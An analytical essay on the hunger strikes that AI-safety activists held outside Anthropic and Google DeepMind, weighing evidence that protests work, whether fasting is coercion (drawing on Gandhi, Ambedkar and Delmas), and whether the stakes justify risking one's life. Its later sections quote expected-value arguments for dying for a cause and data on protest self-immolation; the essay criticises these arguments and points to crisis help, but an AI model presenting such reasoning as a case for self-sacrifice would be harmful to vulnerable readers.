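Researchers know more about ordinary protests than about hunger strikes. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* found moderate evidence that protests shift public opinion, public debate and voting. The effects were fairly small, though a small shift can still matter in politics. The evidence on policy was more mixed, and the effects depended heavily on the political system and existing public opinion. Some studies suggest that protests mostly amplify views people already hold, which would make them less helpful to a cause that most people haven't thought about.

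A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the review had graded the strength of evidence by counting the studies on each side, which can make many weak studies look like strong evidence. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, re-examined the research using only the highest-quality studies. Dickens excluded laboratory experiments because what people say in a lab may not match what they do outside it. This ruled out a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021), which had found that people who read news articles about nonviolent protests express more support for the cause. Dickens was still 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, but warned that it was unclear how far the results generalise.

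In the debate about the strikes, a commenter who had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests put about 90% credence on their being effective, and complained that many people confidently dismiss protests despite this evidence. The commenter was "very uncertain" about hunger strikes, which seemed different enough that the evidence might not apply, but thought the lesson that people's hunches about protest are often wrong still applied.

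That is a good reason to be less sure that the strikes were useless, but it isn't evidence that they helped. Samin replied that he too expected large protest movements to be able to achieve a lot, and that hunger strikes suit very different situations. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone had grounds to be as confident as Samin was about these particular strikes.

### How did the predictions turn out?

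Samin had predicted that the American press would largely ignore the strikes. Trazzi replied within days that Business Insider had already run two pieces and that he had given three interviews in 24 hours. The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News later covered his strike too, he wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. That is a lot of coverage for a seven-day protest by a couple of people, and more than Samin seemed to expect. But Samin had said he would change his mind, even somewhat, only if a story went viral in the US "with a good message", and coverage in well-known outlets doesn't show that any story did.

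The Telegraph's headline called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets", the sort of label that Samin feared. Yet the article explained that tech leaders, including Hassabis, had themselves warned of serious risks, and that some people feared a runaway superintelligence might eliminate humanity, according to ArnoldIT's *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (2025). In his own essay, Trazzi explained that he feared future systems and didn't think current ones could do catastrophic damage. Samin was right that a hunger strike needs explaining, but he seems to have underestimated how often reporters will ask strikers for an explanation.

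He was more accurate about the companies, which stayed silent in public. During their fasts, Reichstadter didn't get his meeting and Trazzi didn't get his statement.

According to InternetUA, Callender said that the Anthropic employees he spoke to were sympathetic. Trazzi had said much the same of DeepMind employees. Both accounts come from the strikers themselves, and people tend to be kind to somebody who is going hungry outside their office. A better test of the strikes' influence would be whether any employees resigned or pressed their managers to change course.

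The commenter who reported the Effective Altruism Forum post about Reichstadter to the moderators predicted that the strike would mostly get attention from people who already agreed, because AI safety was not "on the verge of public salience". The claim about salience now looks wrong. In October 2026 activists held a nationwide protest for a freeze on rapid AI development, including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered. The protest doesn't show, however, that the hunger strikes helped bring AI safety to public attention.

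Another user scheduled an email for 20 December 2025 to remind Trazzi and Samin to look back at the strike together. Trazzi responded with his documentary, released on 8 January 2026, and Samin doesn't seem to have replied publicly. Because Trazzi was one of the strikers, his film is useful evidence of why he went on strike and what he thinks it achieved, but it can't replace an outside assessment.

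### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Knowing what the strikes achieved would require knowing what would have happened without them. Public concern about AI could have grown anyway, because AI systems were improving quickly, the companies themselves were warning about recursive self-improvement, and other activists were marching and blocking doors. The strikers may have contributed to the growing concern, or they may just have been early examples of it.

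Researchers who study large protests can sometimes get around this problem. For example, they compare towns where rain kept people at home with towns that stayed dry, since the weather has nothing to do with local politics. This method needs hundreds of protests, but there have been only about seven AI hunger strikes. Most of them took place outside the same two companies, and several people joined strikes that others had started.

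Harm from a hunger strike would be especially hard to detect. If an official read about the "doom prophets" and decided not to meet with an AI safety group, nobody would hear about it. Press coverage and kind words from passers-by are much easier to notice, so even an honest striker will tend to overestimate the benefits.

Precise forecasts would have helped a little. Samin invited Trazzi to post some in advance, but Trazzi's main public prediction, that the strike would do more good than harm, is very hard to score. Samin's condition about a viral story was better, though he didn't say how many readers a story would need to count as viral.

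A survey experiment could at least test Samin's claim about explanation. Researchers could show some people a news story about a hunger striker and others a story about scientists' warnings, then ask both groups how likely they think AI is to cause extinction. Dickens's caution about lab experiments would apply, but the results would still be better evidence than either side has now.

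## Is a hunger strike emotional coercion?

A hunger strike can influence a company in three ways. The striker can give reasons, for example by handing in a letter or explaining the danger to a reporter. The hardship of the fast can be evidence that the striker is sincere. The fast can also make the company look and feel responsible for a person's suffering, or even death, because the company could end the fast by agreeing to the demand.

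Only the third way is open to the charge of emotional coercion, which means pressing someone to comply by making them feel guilty or afraid of blame for another's suffering, rather than by giving reasons for the demand. The three ways are hard to separate in practice. Machin's *Performances of Death* treats drawing attention to a cause and putting moral pressure on an opponent as two effects of the same act, and adds that a strike can create solidarity among supporters.

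Some people in the AI debate assumed that hunger strikes are meant to coerce. The Effective Altruism Forum commenter who reported the post about Guido Reichstadter to the moderators wrote that a strike is meant both to get public attention and to "coerce an actor" into doing something. The commenter objected that coercion obviously wouldn't work on Anthropic, not that it would be wrong.

A LessWrong commenter who questioned Samuel Shadrach's fast explained how a hunger strike is supposed to put pressure on the people in charge. They may have too much conscience to watch somebody die, or they may fear that the public will blame them or that they will create a martyr. Only the first reason requires them to care about the striker.

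### Gandhi's rule

Gandhi is probably the most famous person to have fasted for a political cause, but he disapproved of most hunger strikes. He called his method of non-violent resistance satyagraha, literally "holding on to truth". Its followers try to change an opponent's mind by accepting suffering themselves instead of inflicting it. In *Non-Violent Resistance*, a collection of his articles, Gandhi (1951) set strict limits on fasting as part of this method.

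In 1926 a correspondent asked Gandhi about a creditor fasting at a rich debtor's door. The debtor had refused arbitration, and the creditor couldn't sue because he was boycotting the British courts. Gandhi still called the fast intimidation. He wrote that people may fast only against their "nearest and dearest", and only for the other person's good. He knew of people who had handed over money against their will out of "a false sense of pity".

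By 1940 Gandhi was stating the rule a little more broadly. The person fasting had to be associated with the person they fasted against, who had to be directly connected with the wrong. Fasting also had to be a last resort, and the person fasting should not be attached to success. Gandhi thought he had broken this last rule in a fast at Rajkot, a princely state. He had made the end of the fast depend on concessions from the ruler, and then asked the Viceroy, the ruler's overlord, to intervene.

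Reichstadter's fast outside Anthropic would have failed most of these tests. He was an outsider to the company, and he made ending his fast conditional on a meeting with Dario Amodei. A striker who hopes that journalists will shame a chief executive into responding also does something close to what Gandhi regretted at Rajkot. But Gandhi's clearest example of a coercive fast was one for personal gain, and none of the AI strikers made demands for personal gain.

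If a fast is more coercive the harder it is to refuse, then Gandhi's rule about affection oddly favors the more coercive kind, because a starving parent is much harder to refuse than a starving stranger. Anthropic ignored Reichstadter for about 30 days, which few sons or daughters could have done to a parent.

Gandhi addressed the charge of coercion in a February 1933 reply to the Reverend Stanley Jones. He said his fast came from love and was coercive only in the way a parent's love is when it keeps a child from doing wrong. That may be a fair account of his motives, but it doesn't make the demands of such a fast any easier to refuse.

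### Ambedkar's objection

One of Gandhi's fasts put pressure on B. R. Ambedkar, who represented the Untouchables, a group that higher-caste Hindus treated as polluting. In 1932 the British government decided to give the Untouchables a fixed number of seats in India's legislatures. According to People's Archive of Rural India's *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar (Vol. 9)*, the Untouchables would elect these members separately and also vote in the general election. Gandhi thought this would divide Hindus, and announced that he would fast to death unless the government withdrew the plan.

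Ambedkar answered on 19 September, the day before the fast began, in a statement he reprinted in *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables*. He hoped Gandhi would not force him to choose "between his life and the rights of my people". He called the fast coercion and predicted that Gandhi's followers would terrorise Untouchables all over the country. He also said his people had the same "right to err" as Gandhi.

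The fast ended after Ambedkar agreed to negotiate and the two sides signed the Poona Pact, which replaced the separate elections with other political safeguards for the Untouchables. Ambedkar was even angrier in the main text of *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), where he called the fast "the worst form of coercion against a helpless people". He also thought Gandhi had been bluffing, and had lost his nerve and settled for less than he had demanded. So in Ambedkar's view, a fast could be coercive even if the person fasting wasn't prepared to die.

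Most of what Ambedkar objected to in Gandhi's fast is missing from the AI strikes. Gandhi was asking a poor and persecuted group to give up political protection, and he was so popular that his death could have led to violence against them. Anthropic is a rich company, and nobody seems to have feared that Reichstadter's death would cause riots. Stopping AI development would hurt Anthropic's employees and investors, but they are not helpless.

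But Ambedkar's point about the right to err does apply. Suppose Amodei honestly believes that the world is safer with a cautious company among the leaders in AI. A man starving outside his office gives him very little reason to change his mind, but makes it more painful to act on his belief. This is a drawback of the tactic, though a fairly small one when the target runs a large company whose decisions affect everybody.

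### Can coercion be justified?

Scholars disagree about what kind of act a hunger strike is. *The Role of Doctors in Hunger Strikes*, a 2017 article in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, finds that some writers treat strikes as communication, others as extreme violence, and others as a psychiatric matter. The philosopher Candice Delmas accepts that hunger strikes can be violent and coercive, but defends them.

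Delmas (2023), in *The Right to Hunger Strike*, notes that "coercion" can mean any way of constraining another person or only a wrongful way. She uses the first sense, so she counts threatening to starve in order to pressure somebody as coercive, but leaves open whether it is wrong. She notes that Gandhi judged the hunger strikes by British suffragettes and Irish republicans more harshly, as tantamount to blackmail.

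Delmas gives two arguments for prisoners' right to hunger strike. One is that prisoners are vulnerable to abuse and often have no adequate way to complain. The other is that people may use coercive tactics to defend their basic interests against oppression.

The first argument applies only weakly to the AI strikers, who were free to publish, vote, lobby and march. Detention Landscapes, which discusses hunger strikes by detainees, quotes the scholar Aitchison, who describes the right to strike as a "surrogate right to political action and participation". Reichstadter didn't need a surrogate because he had the ordinary right, even if using it hadn't got him what he wanted.

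The second argument is more promising for them. If Reichstadter was right that Anthropic was endangering his family without their consent, his fast looks less like blackmail and more like self-defence by unusually gentle means. But this argument depends on whether Anthropic is imposing an unjustified risk, and his willingness to go hungry doesn't show that it is. People who reject his view of AI will therefore tend to reject the argument too.

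### Does a strike make its target look like a villain?

Mikhail Samin's version of the coercion charge was about reputation. He told Michaël Trazzi that a hunger strike is a bad tool for anyone who doesn't want the public to see the target as a villain for refusing. In other protests, people mostly say that a particular decision is wrong, but Samin argued that a hunger strike is designed to make the target look like someone who has chosen to let a person suffer or die.

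Trazzi denied that he had portrayed Demis Hassabis as a villain and asked Samin for evidence. He thought his demand was reasonable given what Hassabis had said publicly about AI safety. He also objected to the suggestion that he saw the people at AI companies as "awful".

Samin's point was about how a hunger strike works, so it applies even though Trazzi's language about Hassabis seems to have been polite. If a man outside an office says he won't eat until someone inside makes a statement, passers-by may blame that person, whether or not the man encourages them to.

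Another LessWrong user asked whether any protest avoids implying that its target is doing wrong. The user said it is hard for a company's leaders not to come across as villains if the accusation is that the company might cause human extinction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks protesters should never make executives look bad, but it doesn't fully answer Samin, who was talking about a different accusation. Campaigners can use arguments about AI to support the claim that a company is endangering the world. A hunger strike also implies that the company's chief executive is being cruel to the striker, even though the striker could start eating at any time.

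A third commenter thought some AI executives might deserve to look like villains. The commenter suspected them of pursuing status and profit, and of believing whatever was most comfortable, instead of seriously checking whether their companies were building something that would kill everyone. The commenter thought this was less likely to be true of Hassabis and Amodei than of other chief executives, but didn't think it could be dismissed even for them.

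One reply pointed out that a hunger strike provides very little evidence about whether an executive has thought carefully about the risks, since one who has could still have a hungry protester outside. Somebody then suggested that the executives' failure to comment was some evidence that they lacked empathy. This is weak evidence at best, because a company might stay silent on its lawyers' advice or to avoid encouraging more strikes.

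One supporter of the strikes saw the reputational pressure as an advantage, arguing that the strikers needed only one chief executive to respond publicly, because the ones who stayed silent would then look worse. Samin doubted that a response from Hassabis would make Amodei look particularly villainous, and offered to bet on it. But he conceded that it might lead a journalist to ask Amodei about the strike, and that Amodei couldn't then easily pretend not to have noticed it.

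Elliot Callender was fairly open about applying pressure through fear of blame when he predicted bad press for Anthropic. He also gave reasons for his demands, so he wasn't relying only on bad press. But his remark is harder to reconcile with Trazzi's picture of a strike without villains.

### Is it unfair to target people who care?

When Reichstadter began his fast, some people wondered why he had chosen Anthropic, which has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than its competitors. A LessWrong commenter gave several reasons:

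- Many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate inside the company.
- Amodei had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI, so he would look bad if he were responsible for any action against the striker.
- Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to agree to a meeting.
- Stop AI had already got into trouble for its protests at OpenAI, so security there might have removed a striker sooner.

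The first and third reasons are compatible with honest persuasion. It makes sense to take an argument to people who already accept part of it, and doing so is also the closest the AI strikes come to following Gandhi's rule. Anthropic's safety researchers are not Reichstadter's family, but they share some of his fears and can act on them.

The second reason is that a person with a conscience is easier to pressure through guilt, and someone who has admitted to a danger is easier to embarrass. If activists always chose their targets this way, the companies that spoke most honestly about risk would face the most pressure, while less scrupulous competitors would be left alone. Executives might respond by saying less about risk. There is no sign that a few hunger strikes have had this effect, but the possibility is a reason for strikers to make the same demand of other companies, as Callender says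 he plans to do with his warning label.

### The empty-threat dilemma

Before Trazzi started his fast, an acquaintance told him in person that the game theory didn't work, and later described the conversation on LessWrong. The acquaintance argued that DeepMind should ignore Trazzi if he wasn't willing to die. If he was willing and did die, DeepMind should still have ignored him, and he would have made the world worse because he could contribute more alive.

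The table sets out the possibilities.

| | DeepMind refuses | DeepMind gives in | What DeepMind should do, on this argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi is not willing to die | He eventually stops and recovers | It has conceded to an empty threat | Ignore him |
| Trazzi is willing to die | He may die, and the movement loses him | He lives, but others learn that such threats work | Still ignore him |

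The argument is strong against a strike that relies entirely on the threat of death, but it has a couple of gaps. First, DeepMind couldn't be certain which case it faced, because Trazzi had set no end date and even a striker who intends to stop can misjudge the danger.

Suppose a company cares only about its own interests. It has an incentive to give in when

*p × B > D + F*

where *p* is the chance that the striker will die if it refuses, *B* is the cost of the blame for a death, *D* is the cost of meeting the demand and *F* is the cost of encouraging future strikers. If *p* is 2% and *B* is 100, to use invented numbers, the company should be willing to pay up to 2 to end the strike. That would come nowhere near persuading Anthropic to abandon AI development, but it might be enough for a meeting or a short statement.

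So even a small threat has some force. The formula also leaves out the bad publicity a company can suffer while the striker is still alive. It predicts only what a selfish company would do, so it can't show that the striker is right to apply the pressure or that the company would be right to give in.

More importantly, the argument leaves out everyone except Trazzi and DeepMind. Several people replied that a hunger strike is mainly a way to get publicity. When a commenter asked Shadrach what would motivate anybody to act if he wasn't going to starve to death, another user answered that people would wonder why he was suffering on purpose and might then look at the arguments. That sort of attention may or may not help, but it doesn't depend on threatening anyone.

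This reply is convincing for a fixed-length fast. If a striker will stop on a set day whatever the company does, giving in won't shorten the fast and refusing won't cause a death. Sky Parker's four-day fast seems to have been of this kind. Denys Sheremet's nearly was, except that a concession from Google could have shortened it. The acquaintance who had argued with Trazzi agreed that Sheremet's plan was "unambiguously not a threat to starve oneself to death".

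Shadrach was thousands of miles from the companies and had ruled out fasting to death unless superintelligence seemed imminent, so the charge of coercion hardly applies to him either. If he did decide to fast to death, the charge could apply, depending on what he demanded and from whom.

A sceptic on LessWrong complained that if the strikers didn't intend anything extreme, they had accidentally "misbranded" their protest. The complaint has some merit, because many people associate the term "hunger strike" with prisoners who are prepared to die. A striker who uses it may therefore exert some of the pressure of a threat without making one. Shadrach called his protest a "fasting livestream" on the first day and a "hunger strike" by the eighth. Announcing the end date prominently would remove most of the ambiguity, but it would probably also make the protest less newsworthy.

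Reichstadter's first fast is the hardest to defend in this way. It had no health limit, so Amodei had reason to think that refusing a meeting could lead to Reichstadter's death. This made the fast coercive in Delmas's broad sense, even though the company never gave in.

### Would giving in reward the next threat?

Governments often refuse to negotiate with hunger strikers because they expect that negotiating would lead to more strikes. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who used this argument in 2015 to justify force-feeding an asylum seeker. The minister said that if he gave in to "emotional blackmail", hundreds or thousands of people would go on hunger strike the next day.

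An AI company has a similar worry. If Anthropic agreed to pause a project because Callender was starving, somebody else could then stop eating to demand that it release a dangerous model without safeguards. The second striker could be just as sincere and hungry, and the company would then have the same reason to give in.

The minister's numbers seem much too high for this case, because people outside prison or detention have many more ways to protest than those inside. The AI strikes have attracted only a handful of participants in over a year, but no company has made a concession in response, so the low turnout doesn't show what would happen if one did. Gandhi took the risk of imitation seriously and warned in 1946 that "ridiculous fasts spread like plague".

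Gandhi's solution was to judge each fast by its cause. In *Fasting And Satyagraha*, a collection of his remarks, he said that if even a great and popular man fasted for an improper cause, his friends should let him die rather than let the cause win. He thought fasting would lose its coercive character if people routinely ignored unworthy fasts. He admitted that people might act against their will out of mistaken sympathy to save someone they loved.

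This is harsh, and it doesn't settle whether friends should try to talk a striker into eating. But it suggests a sensible policy for companies. A company can have good reason to respond to a hunger strike by reading the striker's letter or meeting someone it would otherwise have overlooked. But when it decides whether to grant the demand, it should ask what it would do if the striker were eating normally. A company that followed this policy could agree to a good demand without inviting bad ones, especially if it explained its reasons publicly.

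The policy is harder to follow than it sounds, because a company can easily persuade itself that a demand is unreasonable when meeting it would be expensive. Outsiders would have to judge the company's explanation for themselves.

### Does a cheap demand make a difference?

Trazzi's main defence was that his request was reasonable, and the conditional promise he wanted from DeepMind would have placed very little burden on the company. Reichstadter's condition for eating again was a meeting, which would also have been a small burden.

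A small demand limits the harm that a coercive strike can do. Pressuring an executive into an hour's conversation does much less damage than pressuring him into closing his company. A meeting also lets both sides offer reasons, so Reichstadter was partly using pressure to get the kind of exchange that his critics would prefer.

But a demand can be fair and still be coercive, as Gandhi's creditor shows. A demand that is easy to meet can also increase the pressure, because refusing it looks worse. Many people would understand why Anthropic won't shut down to save one man's health, but it is harder to explain why its chief executive can't give him an hour.

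Pressure can also make a concession less credible. If Hassabis had made the promise on the sixth day of Trazzi's fast, nobody could have been sure that he meant it. The promise might still have been useful, because journalists and campaigners could have held DeepMind to it later, but it would have been weaker evidence of his intentions than one he had volunteered.

Callender's demand for a label warning that AI might kill everyone is much easier to meet than a demand to end AI research, though the label could put off customers. If the warning is accurate and people need to see it, Anthropic should print it even if Callender ends his strike, because his hunger has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

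## Do the claimed stakes justify risking one's own life?

Mikhail Samin had repeatedly asked the 2025 strikers not to risk their lives. One LessWrong commenter objected to this as a general principle, writing that they were willing to die to reduce the risk of human extinction "by a pretty small percentage" and that "the math is trivial".

One death is a small loss compared with extinction, but it is much harder to establish that anyone's death would make extinction less likely.

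### How the sum works

The argument is about expected value. About 8 billion people are alive, so if an action cuts the probability of extinction by *d*, the expected number of lives it saves is

*8 billion × d*

Cutting extinction risk by 1 in 8 billion therefore saves one life in expectation, and any larger cut outweighs the striker's death. A cut of one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the fast had only a 1% chance of killing the striker, a hypothetical figure, a cut of 1 in 800 billion would be enough to break even. Counting people who might live in the future raises the stakes further.

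Many people think it is wrong to endanger someone without their consent, even when the expected benefits outweigh the risks. The commenter agreed that nobody should unilaterally risk other people's lives, but thought this duty "mostly goes away" when the life is one's own. The commenter cited medical ethics, where many guidelines treat researchers who experiment on themselves as a special case. Risking only one's own life also creates better incentives, because the person who decides to take the risk is the one who suffers if it goes wrong.

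### What the sum leaves out

A striker's death could also make extinction more likely. For example, officials might conclude that people who worry about AI are unstable, and stop listening to them. The striker would also lose the chance to do anything else about the problem. Samin told the strikers that they could do much more "alive and well".

The table shows how much these two omissions matter. All the numbers are invented, and the right-hand column subtracts the striker's own life.

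| What the death does | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by 1 in 8 billion | 0 |
| Cuts the risk by 1 in a million | 7,999 |
| Is equally likely to cut or raise the risk by 1 in a million | −1 |
| Cuts the risk by 1 in a million, but the striker's future work would have cut it by 2 in a million | −8,001 |

If help and harm are equally likely, the benefits and harms to everyone else cancel out, leaving only the striker's death. A slight change in the odds determines whether that death does more good than harm. It saves about 160 expected lives if the chance of helping is 51% and the chance of harming is 49%, and loses about 160 if those percentages are swapped. Nobody can predict the effects of a hunger strike that precisely. Higher stakes don't solve the problem, because they multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

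A defender of the calculation could answer that people should act on their best guess, even if it is very uncertain. But the people most likely to act are those with the highest guesses. If a hundred activists each estimate how much good their own death would do, and only one decides to go ahead, that one has probably overestimated it.

A person of 22, Elliot Callender's age, could have forty years of work ahead, so the loss of that work is a serious objection to a fatal fast. The objection is much weaker for a short fast, which takes up a few weeks.

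This kind of calculation can be convincing when somebody has measured the numbers that go into it, but nobody has such figures for dying on hunger strike outside an AI company. In *The Sacrifices We Choose to Make*, Michael Nielsen (2025) describes Zell Kravinsky, a wealthy businessman who gave a kidney to a stranger. Kravinsky had learned that about 1 in 4,000 donors die from the operation, and he concluded that keeping his kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. Some people find this reasoning abhorrent, but the risk was at least known, and the kidney would go to a patient who needed it.

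The possibility of backfire also weakens the commenter's point about duties. If a death could raise the risk of extinction, the striker is risking everyone's life, which is not much like a scientist testing a drug on themselves. "It's my own life" is therefore not a complete defence, although such risks can't always be wrong, because even an ordinary AI campaign could backfire. A death also hurts people who never agreed to it; Guido Reichstadter, for instance, has two children.

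### Samin's doubts about would-be martyrs

Samin accepted much of the argument. He wrote that he would sacrifice his own life for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that he had previously risked unjust prosecution and a long time in prison. But he doubted that the strikers were in that situation. He thought most people who believe they must choose between their life and a large benefit to the world are mistaken.

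He therefore wanted people to set a very high bar, and to "carefully do the math" if they had time. He also proposed that the community assume that most people who decide to sacrifice their lives have miscalculated, especially when others who share their values disagree with them about the consequences.

That assumption can be reasonable even if activists are usually sensible. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 activists really would do more good by dying. If all 100 realise this, and just 1% of the others wrongly believe it about themselves, about 1,000 activists are mistaken and 100 are right. An activist who reaches this conclusion then has only about a 9% chance of being correct. These numbers are invented too, and the true chance could be far lower.

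Somebody who trusts the calculation could reply that 9% is plenty when 8 billion lives are at stake. That reply works if each mistaken death only wastes one life, but it fails if some of the deaths do damage or if the people who died would otherwise have done valuable work. A careful calculation therefore depends much more on whether the deaths would backfire and what else the people could have done than on the multiplication.

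Another participant in the exchange said that if a striker died without causing major change and outcry, the choice would probably look foolish, in the sense that the striker should have known in advance that it was wrong. A bad result doesn't normally prove that a decision was bad, but here several sympathisers had told the strikers beforehand that a death would achieve nothing.

### The proposed rule against self-sacrifice

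One LessWrong commenter proposed a moral rule that people should not give their lives for a cause, even when their own calculation favours it. The commenter didn't think that more careful calculation would be enough.

The commenter thought moral rules exist partly because people consistently misjudge harms and benefits. For example, killing somebody would occasionally do more good than harm, but there is still a moral rule against killing. The commenter accepted that this rule needs some exceptions, perhaps in war, but wanted none in politics, where people are especially bad at weighing risks against benefits. The commenter thought enough people had martyred themselves uselessly to justify a similar rule about one's own life.

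The commenter also worried that suicidal people would use the risk from AI as a reason to die instead of getting help. The commenter expected that only suicidal people would be in danger from a plan that ends with their own death and a 1% better chance for everyone else.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, so a hunger strike that achieved this would easily justify risking one life by expected value. But a person in crisis can assume that figure as easily as a calm person can, so the result doesn't show whether the person is thinking clearly. Anyone who finds themselves reasoning this way about their own life should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or somebody they trust before doing anything else.

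The commenter was probably wrong that only suicidal people are in danger. In *Dying without Killing* (2005), Michael Biggs studied over 500 cases of self-immolation, which he defines as killing oneself, or trying to, for a collective cause without harming anyone else. He concluded that suicidal tendencies and mental illness were not significant motives. His later article *Dying for a Cause—Alone?* adds that a few cases were obviously personal suicides disguised as protest, and a few others suggested a psychiatric disorder.

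His evidence on motives comes from written declarations, survivors, and people who considered the act but didn't go through with it. People may not mention private despair in a political statement, or even recognise it in themselves, so he may have undercounted the cases where it was a motive. Even a few such cases are a good reason not to encourage anybody to decide alone whether the stakes justify risking their life.

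Another user preferred better judgement to a strict rule. This user agreed that many or most people are "kind of insane" on the subject, but thought good institutions could help so that people wouldn't have to do all the thinking themselves.

The rule does seem too broad. Nielsen mentions soldiers who throw themselves on a grenade to save their friends. Such a soldier can see whom he is saving and has no time to find another way. The rule makes more sense for plans in which a death would achieve its aim only through a long series of other people's reactions, because such plans are much easier to misjudge. It also applies to giving up one's life, not to every risk, so it would not forbid a healthy adult from fasting for a week.

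### What does Thich Quang Duc's death show?

One user responded to the proposed rule by posting excerpts from Nielsen's essay, which is mainly about Thich Quang Duc, an elderly Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in Saigon in June 1963.

South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, was a Catholic who discriminated against the country's Buddhist majority. That May, government forces had killed nine people protesting a ban on flying the Buddhist flag. Newspapers around the world printed photographs of Quang Duc's death on their front pages. Within five months, according to Biggs, the United States had tacitly approved a coup against Diem.

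Nielsen writes that the sacrifice "was not in vain". Biggs also thinks it had a tremendous impact. But he warns that movements always combine self-immolation with more ordinary protests, so no one can attribute a movement's success to the deaths alone.

How the Buddhists reached the decision matters more for the LessWrong debate. According to Nielsen, a committee of Buddhist leaders considered a self-immolation only after the government had ignored petitions and protests or met them with force. At least three younger monks volunteered, but the leaders worried that the monks were being impulsive and insisted on a calm, revered elder. Quang Duc then offered himself.

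Thich Nhat Hanh, a monk who had lived with Quang Duc for nearly a year, described him as kind, lucid and calm, according to the University of Utah's entry *Thich Nhat Hanh*. Nhat Hanh insisted that deaths like Quang Duc's were not suicide, which he called one of Buddhism's "most serious crimes".

These Buddhists already had something like the rule that the LessWrong commenter proposed. They made an exception for people who sacrificed their bodies for others, although Biggs notes that Buddhists disputed whether religious suicide was ever legitimate. In 1963 a committee decided who could use the exception, and it refused at least three people. The committee was fairly close to the institution that the other LessWrong user wanted.

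The AI strikers had nothing similar. Reichstadter acted on his own when he fasted outside Anthropic. Michaël Trazzi went ahead even though an acquaintance had argued against his plan. Friends could advise them, but nobody had the authority to turn them down.

A community can also make it harder for somebody to back out. Quang Duc volunteered on 9 June and died on 11 June, so he had only two days to reconsider. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, several monks blocked a fire engine that came to the scene. A group of frightened AI activists might restrain a would-be martyr, but it might also talk the person into martyrdom. A committee would help only if its members were willing to refuse and the volunteer could withdraw without shame.

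After reading the excerpts, the commenter who had proposed the rule said their view hadn't changed much. That seems reasonable, because Quang Duc's case was exceptional. Biggs found that he had a movement's endorsement, while the vast majority of people who killed themselves in protest acted alone.

### Useless deaths and imitation

To avoid looking only at famous cases, Biggs searched English-language newspapers and newswires from 1963 to 2002. He found 533 individual acts, including attempts that people survived, and estimated that the true total was between 800 and 3,000. Most had little or no effect, and only "a handful" had a tremendous impact.

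If a handful means about five, that is less than 1% of the cases he found. The share among all cases is probably lower, because newspapers are more likely to miss a death that nobody reacts to. This supports the claim that useless martyrdom is common. It doesn't by itself refute the expected-value argument, since a 1% chance of a tremendous impact could still be worth a life, but it does mean that Quang Duc's impact was not typical.

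AI activists also have reason to expect worse results. Biggs explains that a person's willingness to die can convince bystanders that an injustice is serious, unless they see the act as a sign of psychiatric disorder. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had already compared even Reichstadter's fast to "delusional self-harm". The Vietnamese Buddhists could also point to people whom the government had just killed. AI activists are mainly worried about a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so bystanders have less reason to see an activist's death as a response to a real injustice.

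Deaths of this kind also inspire more deaths. By 1969 more than 80 people in at least 15 countries had killed themselves in protest or tried to, and Biggs traces almost all of these acts back to Quang Duc. The largest wave came in India in 1990, after the government proposed reserving more university places and government jobs for lower castes. Within ten weeks, at least 220 people, mostly students from privileged castes, set out to kill themselves in protest.

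Nielsen calls many of the acts in Biggs's count pointless, "even evil". He suspects that many of the Indian protesters lacked meaning in their lives and mistook a grand gesture for meaning. He offers no evidence for this, and Biggs's findings on motives give it little support. But the Indian wave shows that people can copy a form of protest for a cause that its originator might have hated.

Self-immolations have continued since Biggs's count ended. In *Self-immolation by Tibetans*, he reports that more than thirty Tibetans had set themselves on fire since March 2011, and that many people in North Africa followed the example of Mohammad Bouazizi, whose self-immolation in Tunisia sparked the Arab Spring.

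A would-be martyr should therefore consider the people who might copy the act, some of whom could be younger or more vulnerable. Trazzi hoped that others would follow him, according to the acquaintance who had argued with him, and Denys Sheremet did. This did little harm, because Sheremet planned to stop within three weeks. But a sceptic on LessWrong pointed out that a striker who isn't willing to die could attract somebody who is, and said it would be "pretty bad" to draw another person into more danger than the striker would accept himself.

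These precedents are less informative about how likely a hunger striker is to die. Biggs left hunger strikes out of his count because a hunger striker only threatens to die, whereas self-immolation is unconditional. A hunger striker has weeks to change their mind, and friends and doctors have time to persuade them to stop. In Stephen Scanlan's study, few of the hunger strikers died.

### Was anybody planning to die?

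When a LessWrong user objected that the 2025 strikers didn't seem to be seriously risking their lives, a defender of self-sacrifice replied that the argument was about a "stronger principle". The defender thought it could also be reasonable to make a specific demand and die if the target refused. None of the AI strikers is known to have explicitly made that threat.

For fixed-length fasts, the argument is largely hypothetical. Sheremet was unlikely to die within his three-week limit, so whether his fast was worthwhile depended almost entirely on its other likely effects, good and bad. Trazzi had set no end date, but he stopped on medical advice, so he evidently wasn't determined to die either.

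Samuel Shadrach came closest to saying when he might die for the cause. His condition was that superintelligence be more than 50% likely to arrive within a year. This makes some sense, because with less than a year left he would have much less future work to give up. But urgency wouldn't make his death more effective. The fatal Irish fasts of 1981 lasted between six and eleven weeks, so a similar fast would leave the United States and China about ten months at most to agree on the treaty he wanted. And if the probability were only just over 50%, there would be nearly an even chance that superintelligence was more than a year away, and he would have lost time in which he could have done something useful.

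The question was less hypothetical for Reichstadter, whose first fast was open-ended. It may become practical for Callender if he continues as long as he has suggested.

Davis reports that Callender would stop if he found a better use for his time. That condition takes into account the future work that the simple sum leaves out. But he has to compare the strike with the alternatives himself, while he is starving and after telling reporters how long he might continue.

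Hunger strikers also decide repeatedly whether to risk their lives. Each extra day seems to add only a little danger, while stopping can feel like wasting the days already fasted. Shadrach extended his fast after the first week, although he still ruled out dying. A striker without such a limit could gradually reach the dangerous stage without ever concluding that the cause was worth dying for.

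## If AI may kill everyone, why do so few believers take drastic action?

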